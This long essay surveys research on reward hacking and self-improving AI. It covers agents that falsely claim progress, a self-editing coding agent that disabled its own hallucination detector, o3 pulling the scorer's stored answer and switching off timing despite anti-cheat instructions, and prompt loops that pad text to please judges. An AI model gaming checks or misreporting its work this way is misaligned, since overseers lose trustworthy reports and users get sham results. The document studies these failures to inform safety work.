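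Feedback can even repair a rubric. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) gave five models creative writing tasks with a line hidden in the rubric that promised top marks for using a particular irrelevant word. The word appeared in 59% of first drafts. Each model then explained why its draft was good, rewrote the rubric and wrote again, and the rate fell to 3.2%. Telling the models not to game the rubric left the rate at about 42%. However, this loophole was a line of text that a model could delete, whereas GPT-3.5 overrated its essays using a rubric with no such line.

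### Agents that grade their own progress

According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), almost every new refinement system of 2026 bases its criticism on something outside the model, such as the result of running code. Agents that work unattended for long periods often have no such check and may judge their own progress.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A program simulated the visitors and counted sign-ups, and the agent had no access to it. In each of six cycles the agent proposed a change, and one of three methods decided whether to keep it. The researchers ran each method three times, starting from about 33 sign-ups:

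| What decided whether to keep a change | Kept changes that did not help | Best sign-ups reached | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulated sign-up count | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles. In one run that relied on its claims, the first three changes did increase sign-ups. Removing two steps took them from 33 to 47, a clear headline and button took them to 95, and dropping a verification step took them to 104. The agent then added a line about satisfied customers, an email box and a testimonial, all standard marketing advice. Sign-ups fell to 91, but the agent's record listed all six changes as improvements.

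This method kept any change that came with a reason, so it didn't test how well the agent could criticise itself. The stronger model is the better test because it was given the complete files, every difference from the previous version and its own past verdicts, and was told to reject a change unless the evidence supported it. It still accepted many harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the helpful ones.

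Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task where the page itself showed whether it met five stated requirements, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes. So on the first task it seems to have lacked information more than skill, since nothing in a website's files shows how visitors will react. A judge that looked at one of Turry's cards would have the same difficulty predicting whether a customer would open the letter.

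The exact percentages mean little because Park and Choi wrote the formula for the simulated visitors. It penalised heavy pages, which is why testimonials did badly. The last row shows 0% because that method kept only changes that raised the count. The count is also a proxy. It rose when email verification was removed, a change the judge in one run had sensibly rejected because it would let in unverified accounts.

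A single anonymised deployment led to the experiment. An agent loop ran a consumer web service for about six weeks and accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. The loop rewarded new analysis, so even noticing the stagnation could count as progress. Park and Choi offer the case only as motivation.

### Revising a stored prompt

Many AI systems work from a standing prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before every task. Developers can improve the prompt automatically by having one model rewrite it, trying the new version on test cases, and keeping it if the score goes up. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops, mostly for reviewing contracts. The reviewing model had to decide whether a clause broke the rules, mark the offending words and explain the problem. A judge then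 compared the explanation with one from a human reviewer.

The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. Nobody told the prompt-rewriting model about this, but its revisions came to exploit it. One new prompt made every explanation begin with a fixed preamble full of those terms. This is the revision mentioned earlier, which raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the system more precise at finding defects.

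Wahi calls the gain entirely lexical. That may be slightly too harsh, because the same judge had also failed at least one sound explanation for lacking an expected phrase. The original score of 23.1% may therefore have been low partly because of the judge's mistakes, which the preamble corrected. Either way, the rise doesn't show whether the system had become better at reviewing contracts. The test sets that scored explanations separately held at most 19 cases each, so if the figures come from one of them, the rise amounts to at most about eleven answers.

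An inflated essay misleads its readers, but a preamble stored in a prompt would appear in the review of every later contract until somebody removed it. In another, more harmful case of Wahi's, a fault in the software that imported human decisions had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The reviewing model correctly flagged the omission, but the loop counted this as an error, and the next revision deleted the tax rules from the prompt for all future reviews.

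In an early prototype, the loop was improving a judge of software quality and replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. These 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop selected the placeholder as the best version of the rubric, and only a human audit caught the problem.

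Scores can also rise because of how the procedure selects drafts. *mimeo* (2026) describes a system that turns experts' published work into instruction files for AI agents. A model scores its own draft against a checklist, revises it, and keeps the version with the highest score, so the final score cannot be lower than the first. Average scores rose by 0.75 points for one kind of file and 1.25 for another. The paper warns that this score is not an independent measure of quality.

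One advantage of stored prompts is that people can read them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) optimised prompts against scores they knew were faulty. In one task, a model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list its doubts about each link. The grader also read the doubts, so honest criticism could lower the score. Prompts that often led to hacking usually contained a plain description of the trick, such as an instruction to present every link as valid. When the researchers had another model delete those lines, hacking fell and the quality of the work rose. They also trained models directly on the same faulty scores, and those models mentioned the trick less consistently in their written reasoning.

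The test somewhat favoured prompts. In most runs Biddulph and Carroll asked the optimising model to look for tricks, and they told the model that cleaned the prompts which trick to remove. Someone reviewing the contract prompt would have had to work out, without being told, that a dull preamble was there to please a judge.

### Goblins in the training data

The same habit can move from a prompt into a model. In a comparison of optimisation methods, Wahi explains how this could happen. A prompt makes some behaviour more common, a judge selects outputs that contain it, and developers later train a model on them. Deleting the prompt then no longer removes the behaviour.

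OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar process that began with a reward. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and nobody pursued them further at the time.

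The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, that is

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI compared pairs of training outputs for the same task, one with a goblin or gremlin and one without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature version higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Nobody had intended to reward creatures, but mentioning them was an easy way to sound playful, much as absurdity was an easy way for agg's model to sound funny.

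OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, creature words also became more common without the prompt, and by nearly the same proportion. This is consistent with their concentration in Nerdy responses. If mentions tripled from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it, about 72% of mentions would still be in Nerdy responses, which make up 2.5% of the total.

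Reusing the model's outputs gave the habit another way to spread. OpenAI used some of them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples. Suppose that 4% of a model's replies mention a goblin and that a selection step is twice as likely to keep those replies. Their share of the next training set is

(2 × 4) ÷ (2 × 4 + 96) = 7.7%.

If the next model reproduces that share and the selection repeats, the figure rises to 14.3% and then to 25%. Removing the preference at that point stops the growth but doesn't reverse it, because a quarter of the examples still contain goblins and the next model learns from them.

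OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures dropped. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. A wider search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but this came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent, to avoid those words.

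The case is good evidence that a habit can spread beyond the setting in which developers rewarded it. It is weaker evidence that a habit persists after the reward is removed, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause. Training with the Nerdy reward may have changed the model's style in general, or the recycled examples may have caused most of the spread. OpenAI doesn't separate these effects, and only a training run that left out the reward or the examples could show how much each contributed.

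Goblins were also easy to find, because anyone could search for the word. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports feedback whose effect can't be found by searching for a word. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, solved school mathematics problems and trained on its own judgments of its solutions. In the first of five runs, the share of solutions it judged correct rose from 65.2% to 81.3%, while the share that were actually correct went from 24.2% to 23.4%. The model's approval of its own solutions rose similarly in two of the other four runs.

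Using another company's model as the judge would not have solved the problem in that first run. Qwen3-4B approved 34.5% of the wrong solutions before training and 61.7% afterwards, although Gemma had never trained against it. The approval rate stayed within one problem of the true accuracy only when the reward came from a verifier that worked out each answer without seeing Gemma's solution. Accuracy barely changed with that reward either, but the score now reflected that. The method requires each problem to have an answer that a second model can reach independently, which a thank-you note does not have.

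## Does a system that rewrites itself drift further from what was wanted?

Training changed Gemma's judgments but not the program that ran the training. In Urban's story, Turry rewrites its training program too, and this is how a careless sentence about notes leads to disaster. The claim that a system drifts further when it rewrites itself therefore needs to be stated precisely.

When a machine rewrites itself, the rewrite amplifies the error in its goal if the machine afterward scores higher by its own measure while people get less of what they wanted. A higher score alone doesn't show that the error grew, since Turry's early improvements raised its ratings and also made its handwriting better.

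### How self-improvement could widen the gap

There are three ways in which this might happen:

- Harder search. The machine has the same options as before but looks through them more thoroughly. When Robotica's scorer chose from 100 drafts instead of 10, the expected true value fell from 6.91 to 2.93. A rewrite that let the machine produce ten times as many drafts for the same money would do the same damage.
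- New options. In the lab, Turry can raise its count only by moving its arm faster. Later it can build machines and take over land, and the same goal then favours a very different plan.
- A changed measure. The machine tampers with the test that judges it.

Strictly speaking, Turry's goal doesn't drift. Turry gets better at pursuing it by searching harder and gaining new options, but it never changes how it measures success.

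In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between "evaluator drift", a change in the criteria that decide which updates survive, and "selection distortion", bad choices of update, which a fixed but biased evaluator can also produce. They add that finding cumulative harm requires examining the versions in between, since a fault in the last version may come from a single step.

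### Updates that pass every test and still do harm

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) proves that a self-improvement loop can go wrong even if nothing in it cheats and its test works as designed. In the paper's model, an AI system is a program that proposes replacements for itself, and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests, accepts or rejects each one. The gate has to finish, so it counts a task as solved only if the program gives the right answer within a time limit, whereas the true score counts every right answer, however long it takes.

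Suppose Robotica tests its software on six kinds of note and allows one minute for each. The first version writes all six correctly but takes slightly more than a minute every time. Moser and colleagues' construction then runs as follows:

| Version | Correct within a minute | Correct but slower | Wrong | Gate's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
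| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one kind of note and ruins another. The gate had already counted both as failures because they were slow, so it records a gain of one and no loss. With 2k tasks, the same pattern can continue for k updates, and after i of them

gate's score = i

true score = 2k − i.

Moser and colleagues advise developers to keep the short time limit for everyday use and occasionally re-test with a longer one. With a two-minute limit, the four versions would score 6, 5, 4 and 3, which would make the decline obvious. But the longer test must include an older version, because version 3, the newest, has no slow notes left and scores 3 under either limit. A developer who re-tested only version 3 would see no difference between the two tests.

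The proof shows that such a chain of updates is possible, but not that it is likely. An update that sped up one kind of note and ruined nothing would raise the gate's score by the same single point as a harmful update, so the gate is no more likely to accept the harmful one. Harmless updates leave the true score unchanged, so how far it falls depends on how many harmful ones turn up. Harmful updates are plausible in practice, because leaving out careful checks is an easy way to make a program faster. It also matters whether speed is part of the real goal, since version 3 is the best of the four for a customer who needs a note within a minute.

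The paper's main theorems show that if programs may run for any length of time, no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof builds a program that contains the gate and runs it on the program's own code. The program then gives a wrong answer if the gate accepts it and the right answer if the gate rejects it, so the gate is mistaken either way. A time limit on programs blocks this construction, because the gate needs longer than the limit to test its candidates, and a program that must first run the whole gate times out. The same limit also creates the blind spot in the table. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person.

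### Bigger networks, worse driving

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave early evidence in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that more capable agents do more damage with a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on these rewards and measured the true reward separately. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size.

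In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to steer a car from a slip road onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car before it merged. The cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join, so the average speed rose even though the cars on the slip road were stuck. The small networks had not got gradually worse, so nobody could have predicted this from a decline in their behaviour.

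Other tests in the paper help to separate the effect of searching harder from the effect of having new options. When an agent trained for longer on a flawed Riverraid reward, the true reward at first rose along with the proxy and later fell. When a traffic agent had new options because it could control acceleration more finely, the true reward fell although the proxy hardly changed, so an agent can do more harm without getting a better score.

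Four of the flawed rewards caused no such fall. One rewarded a Riverraid agent for surviving and for shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. Both rewards therefore went up, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

These networks were small, and people made them bigger rather than the networks enlarging themselves, so the study is only indirect evidence about self-improvement. Its main finding also doesn't hold everywhere. In the same year, Gao and colleagues reported no extra over-optimisation in the larger of their two language models.

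### An agent that disabled its own check

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent of the same name that edits its own program. The agent changes the tools and instructions around its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not the model itself. The system tests each new version and keeps an archive of working versions, any of which can become the starting point for further changes. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20%. It also solved 28.9% of a second benchmark that had played no part in the selection, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, so at least a good part of the improvement was real.

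The gaming occurred in a smaller experiment. In long sessions, Claude sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers had the system work on this fault and scored each version from 0 to 2 on three tasks. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's program wrote to its log whenever a tool ran. Markers in Claude's own text meant that Claude was imitating a tool call.

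One version got a perfect 2.0 by removing the code that logged the markers, although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone. This disabled the detector without fixing the underlying fault. Another version reached 1.67 legitimately, partly by deleting tool results from the text when no tool had run. A loop that kept only the highest-scoring version would have discarded the legitimate one.

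This is a clear case of a self-editing system changing its measure, which Turry never does. However, the change came after only two edits, so it doesn't show an error growing over many generations. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and found gaming more frequent when they left it visible. Hiding the code evidently wasn't enough, because the agent could still edit the log that the detector depended on.

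A single bad edit does more harm if later versions inherit it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a working agent and its own method of rewriting. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed certificates, proofs of identity that a website issues to itself. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the identity check. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds without the planted tasks. The result shows an error persisting rather than getting worse, and the experimenters had introduced its cause deliberately.

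### Longer programs, bigger gaps

Agents that write large programs offer a better view of what harder search does. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set 30 programming tasks in which the model solutions ranged from about 1,500 lines of code, for a program that reads a simple data format, to about 110,000, for the core of an operating system. The agents could run one set of tests as often as they liked, and each of those tests checked a single feature. A hidden set combined the same features, as real use would, and asked for nothing beyond the written specification. The measure is

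gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap was larger for bigger programs. At the 90th percentile, the level that nine runs in ten stay below, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the model solution. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor for any one task.

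In the most extreme case, OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. One attempt was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later attempt in the same search was a 2,900-line table of ready-made answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it selected attempts by their scores on the visible tests. The table resembles Robotica's trick note, except that a compiler built this way fails as soon as anyone uses it.

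Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built parts that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its feature for grouping records couldn't find columns that its feature for joining tables had added. Most people would call that a badly built program, but its perfect score on the visible tests is still misleading.

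In SpecBench, more capable models had smaller gaps, mainly because they did better on the hidden tests. But longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse as the search went on. A self-improving agent would presumably write sounder programs, but it would also search for longer and take on bigger jobs. SpecBench can't show which effect would be larger, and its agents were rewriting a product, not themselves.

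Better visible tests helped only sometimes. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

### An agent that rewrote itself and gamed less

Some of the same researchers then built a loop in which gaming declined. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) presented AIDE², an agent that improves code and, one level up, improves itself.

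At the lower level, the agent works on research tasks such as training a model to make better predictions. It tries many solutions, sees a public score for each, and submits one. The researchers then score that solution on private data. At the upper level, another agent edits the first agent's program, and the new version attempts all the tasks again on the same budget. Its grade is

grade = average private score of the solutions it submits,

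and the loop keeps an edit only if the grade beats the best so far.

The agent that does the tasks never sees the private scores, so a trick that raises only the public score doesn't help it. About a quarter of the edited versions that ran well enough to be graded but were rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score. A loop that relied on the public score might have accepted them.

In eight days, the upper agent proposed 99 edits and the loop accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers had developed over two years. Because the upper agent saw the grades and made so many attempts, it could have fitted its edits to those particular tasks. To check this, the researchers ran the final agent on four outside benchmarks, where it matched or beat the human-built agent.

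They measured reward hacking on a kind of task that the loop had never used. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI on graphics chips. They saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels to work in the training of three types of model. They counted a kernel as hacking if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original by itself but kept less than half of its speed-up during training, or crashed there. There were 38 combinations of kernel and model, so the published percentages correspond to quite small numbers:

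| Agent | Reward hacking | Combinations out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Version from step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final version, from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 to 12 is substantial, though the combinations aren't independent, since many share a model. The final agent's lead over the human-built one is three combinations, which could easily be luck. The definition also counts a kernel as hacking if it was genuinely fast in isolation but disappointing in use. The rate would also fall if an agent found fewer speed-ups, because a kernel with no speed-up can't count as hacking.

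Hacking declined even though nobody had asked for that. One accepted change added a standing reminder to the agent's prompts that private data would decide the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. Such a line was worth keeping because the grading was hidden. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that changes of this kind may explain the decline, but they didn't test the changes one by one.

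Another change affected scoring on a task whose private scoring script crashed if a single test case failed. The agent added a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired a broken evaluation instead of exploiting it, but the repair could also raise the agent's own grade, since one failure no longer spoiled the other results. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the edit that raised the score disabled the detector.

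All the authors work at Weco AI, which develops agents of this kind, and the human-built agent is its product. The company has an obvious interest in showing that self-improvement is safe and effective, but it has also published results that don't flatter it. SpecBench comes from Weco AI too, and the search procedure that picked the table of answers over the real compiler was an earlier version of AIDE. Still, the hacking figures come from one eight-day run with no participants from outside the company.

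These studies suggest that whether a self-rewriting system drifts further from what was wanted depends on how its versions are selected. In the compiler search, versions were selected by a score that the agent could see and exploit, and the result was a fake. Hacking declined in AIDE², where the score was hidden. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and the natural test would be to run AIDE² twice, once with each kind of score. A hidden score is still a proxy. The one used in AIDE² did not measure whether people could understand the agent, and Srikanth and colleagues report that the evolved versions are complex and hard to interpret, with parts that may do nothing.

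The run offers little support for the other half of Urban's claim, that each improved machine is better at making the next improvement. Pu and colleagues say that evidence for this would require the old and new improvers to start from the same system with the same resources, and the new one to produce better updates. Srikanth and colleagues came close to such a test with AIDE². They gave the version from step 47 the job of editing and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role, with three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but three runs were too few to be sure.

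### How much of AI research AI now does

Laboratories already use AI for much of the work of building AI. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's model Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a lower figure. The Next Web also describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. METR finds that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

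These numbers don't translate directly into speed. In its risk report of August 2026, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises, Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That fits with a very high share of the code. If writing code takes half the time on a project and AI does 90% of it instantly, the project still needs 55% of the original time, and the speed-up is

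1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.8.

In September, OpenAI published an account of how AI is speeding up its work, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote separately about the new dangers this brings. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic report warns that under full recursive self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood". This is a forecast about a loop that doesn't exist yet. Neither AIDE² nor the Darwin Gödel Machine has tested it, because both left the underlying model unchanged.

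The laboratories' loop differs from Turry's in two ways. People still direct the work and review its results, whereas nobody checks Turry's decisive improvements. Turry also keeps one goal throughout, while a laboratory trains each new model on new data and with new rewards, so what the model learns to pursue can change from one version to the next. OpenAI's goblins spread in this way, through a reward and recycled examples that people had chosen. As models take over more of that choosing, a flaw in one model's judgment could shape the rewards for its successor, which might then pursue a different goal.

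## Would a more capable system know what was meant, and would that help?

A more capable successor might also notice a mistake in the goal it was given. Many people who hear Urban's story object on these grounds. Turry learns English from books, picks up slang from the internet and outwits every government on Earth, so they think it must have worked out that Robotica wanted letters people would open, and that nobody wanted a planet covered in cards.

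The usual reply is that Turry probably does work out what its engineers meant, but that it keeps writing cards anyway, because knowing what someone wants is different from wanting it too. People know that natural selection gave them a sex drive because it leads to children, and they still use contraception. They care about what evolution made them care about, which is not the same as what evolution was selecting for.

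### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this reply its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and working out how to achieve goals. That skill can serve any goal, so improving it doesn't push a machine towards a more sensible one.

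The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions, but the following two don't help Robotica. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a machine with the goal of being stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long if it could rewrite itself.

Some critics argue from moral philosophy that there are moral truths, and that a fully rational agent who grasped them would be moved to act on them. Bostrom answers that his thesis would hold even if they were right, because a machine could lack that kind of rationality and still be very good at prediction and planning.

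In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to using the orthogonality thesis to argue for catastrophe, because the argument relies on two meanings of intelligence. The claim that machines will overtake people in every field assumes general intelligence, which in humans includes thinking about whether a goal is worth having. The thesis assumes only instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching goals already given. Someone who uses general intelligence to explain how Turry becomes so powerful can't switch to instrumental intelligence to explain why it never questions the cards.

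This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that Robotica would have been safe. A machine that questions its goal has to judge it by some standard, and if its only standard is the number of cards, it will approve of the goal. Müller and Cannon have a stronger case if reflection can produce new standards, as it seems to in people, but nobody knows whether it would in a machine.

A more practical limit is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. It allows for a highly intelligent system whose overriding goal is to produce cards, but it gives no reason to expect that the methods people use to build AI would produce one.

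### What language models change

Turry gets its goal before it can read, so the goal is already in place when it comes to understand what its engineers meant. Language models learn in roughly the opposite order. Developers first train them on human writing, which teaches them a great deal about what people want and what they leave unsaid. The models can therefore already interpret instructions when developers start training them to carry out tasks.

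This partly answers Amodei and colleagues' doubt that a designer could ever list all the common-sense constraints on a task. A language model told to write as many notes as it can doesn't need the full list, because it has learned from text about offices that such a request is limited by a budget, a list of customers and a closing time. A modern developer can therefore rely on a lot of shared background that Turry's engineers had to fit into one sentence and a rating.

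But the objection assumes that a system that understands what was meant will act on that understanding, even if later training rewarded something else. Researchers can test this by asking a model that has gamed a task whether it did what the user wanted.

### Models that know they are cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such a test. One task asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, and the scorer compared the kernel's output with a correct answer that it had already calculated. The program o3 wrote searched the running scorer for that answer and returned it. It also switched off a step that the scorer needed to measure the time properly, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

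All ten answers concern a single plan, so they amount to one well-checked case. On some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its actions were in line with what the user wanted, though METR says that on many it seemed well aware that it was cheating. An answer given afterwards also doesn't prove that o3 considered the user's wishes at the time. Its private reasoning provides some evidence about that. METR built a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. In the flagged cases that METR reviewed, o3 had reasoned about the trick in much the same terms as it used in its output. It was carrying out a plan, unlike the boat in Coast Runners, which had no concept of a race.

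A more direct test is to tell the model in advance what is wanted. METR asked o3 to make a program run faster and added one of four instructions to the prompt, with 20 runs for each. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, and METR admits that the scenario was contrived enough for o3 to see through it.

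These rates come from a single task on which o3 often cheated, so we can infer little from them about ordinary work. Across HCAST, METR's general collection of software tasks, an early version of o3 hacked in only 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, at about 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that this is partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function on the RE-Bench tasks, which made cheating easier and may have led it to consider cheating in the first place.

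METR also considers the more innocent possibility that a model treats such tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. That might explain the kernel, but it fits less well with runs in which the prompt ruled out cheating. METR also paid people to attempt the same tasks. They too could have earned more by cheating, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way.

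These models were from early 2025, but reports of the same behaviour continued into 2026. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* recounts a METR test in which an Anthropic agent used a loophole after being told not to cheat or use workarounds. But the best models in Gray Swan's tracker of December 2026 cheated in only about 1% of runs. So a model can understand what the user wants and still act against it, though developers can evidently make this much rarer.

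### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training a model with reward doesn't necessarily teach it to want reward. So a desire for reward may not explain why a model would act against a wish it understands. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the system, and the system itself need not ever receive it. When an action gets a high reward, the adjustment strengthens whatever processing inside the system led to that action, and this processing may have had nothing to do with reward.

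Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a robot that collects rubbish. Training might leave the robot with a pattern such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the visual field, grab it", which influences what the robot does when certain situations activate it. The reward explains why the pattern is there, but the robot isn't thinking about reward when it reaches for a can.

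In the same way, GOOD ratings might leave Turry with a strong tendency to write neat letters whenever it sees a blank card, without making it pursue the ratings themselves. Turry then wouldn't hold an old sample up to the camera just because that would be an easy way to get GOOD. It would first have to try the trick, by accident or by reasoning, and be rewarded for it. This may be why a system doesn't always find the easiest way to raise its score. It also helps explain how goal misgeneralisation can happen.

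Turner's argument allows that reward could become the goal. If a system earned a high score by working out what the grader was checking and then doing that, training would strengthen this pattern like any other and produce a system that pursues its grader's approval. A language model trained on text about graders and tests can have such a pattern, unlike a boat that moves at random.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

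It is hard to tell by watching a model whether it works for its grader or its user, because the same behaviour usually satisfies both. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the difference. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They distinguish this from reward hacking, which a model can do out of narrow habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without considering a grader at all. A reward-seeking model can also behave impeccably, as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

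They began with a trivial matter of programming style. In the language Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact one-line expression called a comprehension. The researchers generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote programs, and the measure was

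grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them and users don't − share when users like them and the grader doesn't.

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about zero. A positive gap means that the grader's preference wins.

The two parties' preferences have to conflict. In early trials the researchers planted only one preference at a time, and models assumed that everybody else shared it. A model that learned that the grader liked comprehensions might then use them to please its users. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. In one example, a model saw the grader's preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead.

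To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gap usually pointed to the right party. But the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame that model's training rather than the method, because the original model had already favoured the grader. A better check came from two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short programming tasks, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points for one, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other it was 15, compared with 2.

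They then applied the method to four saved copies of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. They tested three features of programming style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and inconsistent on the other two.

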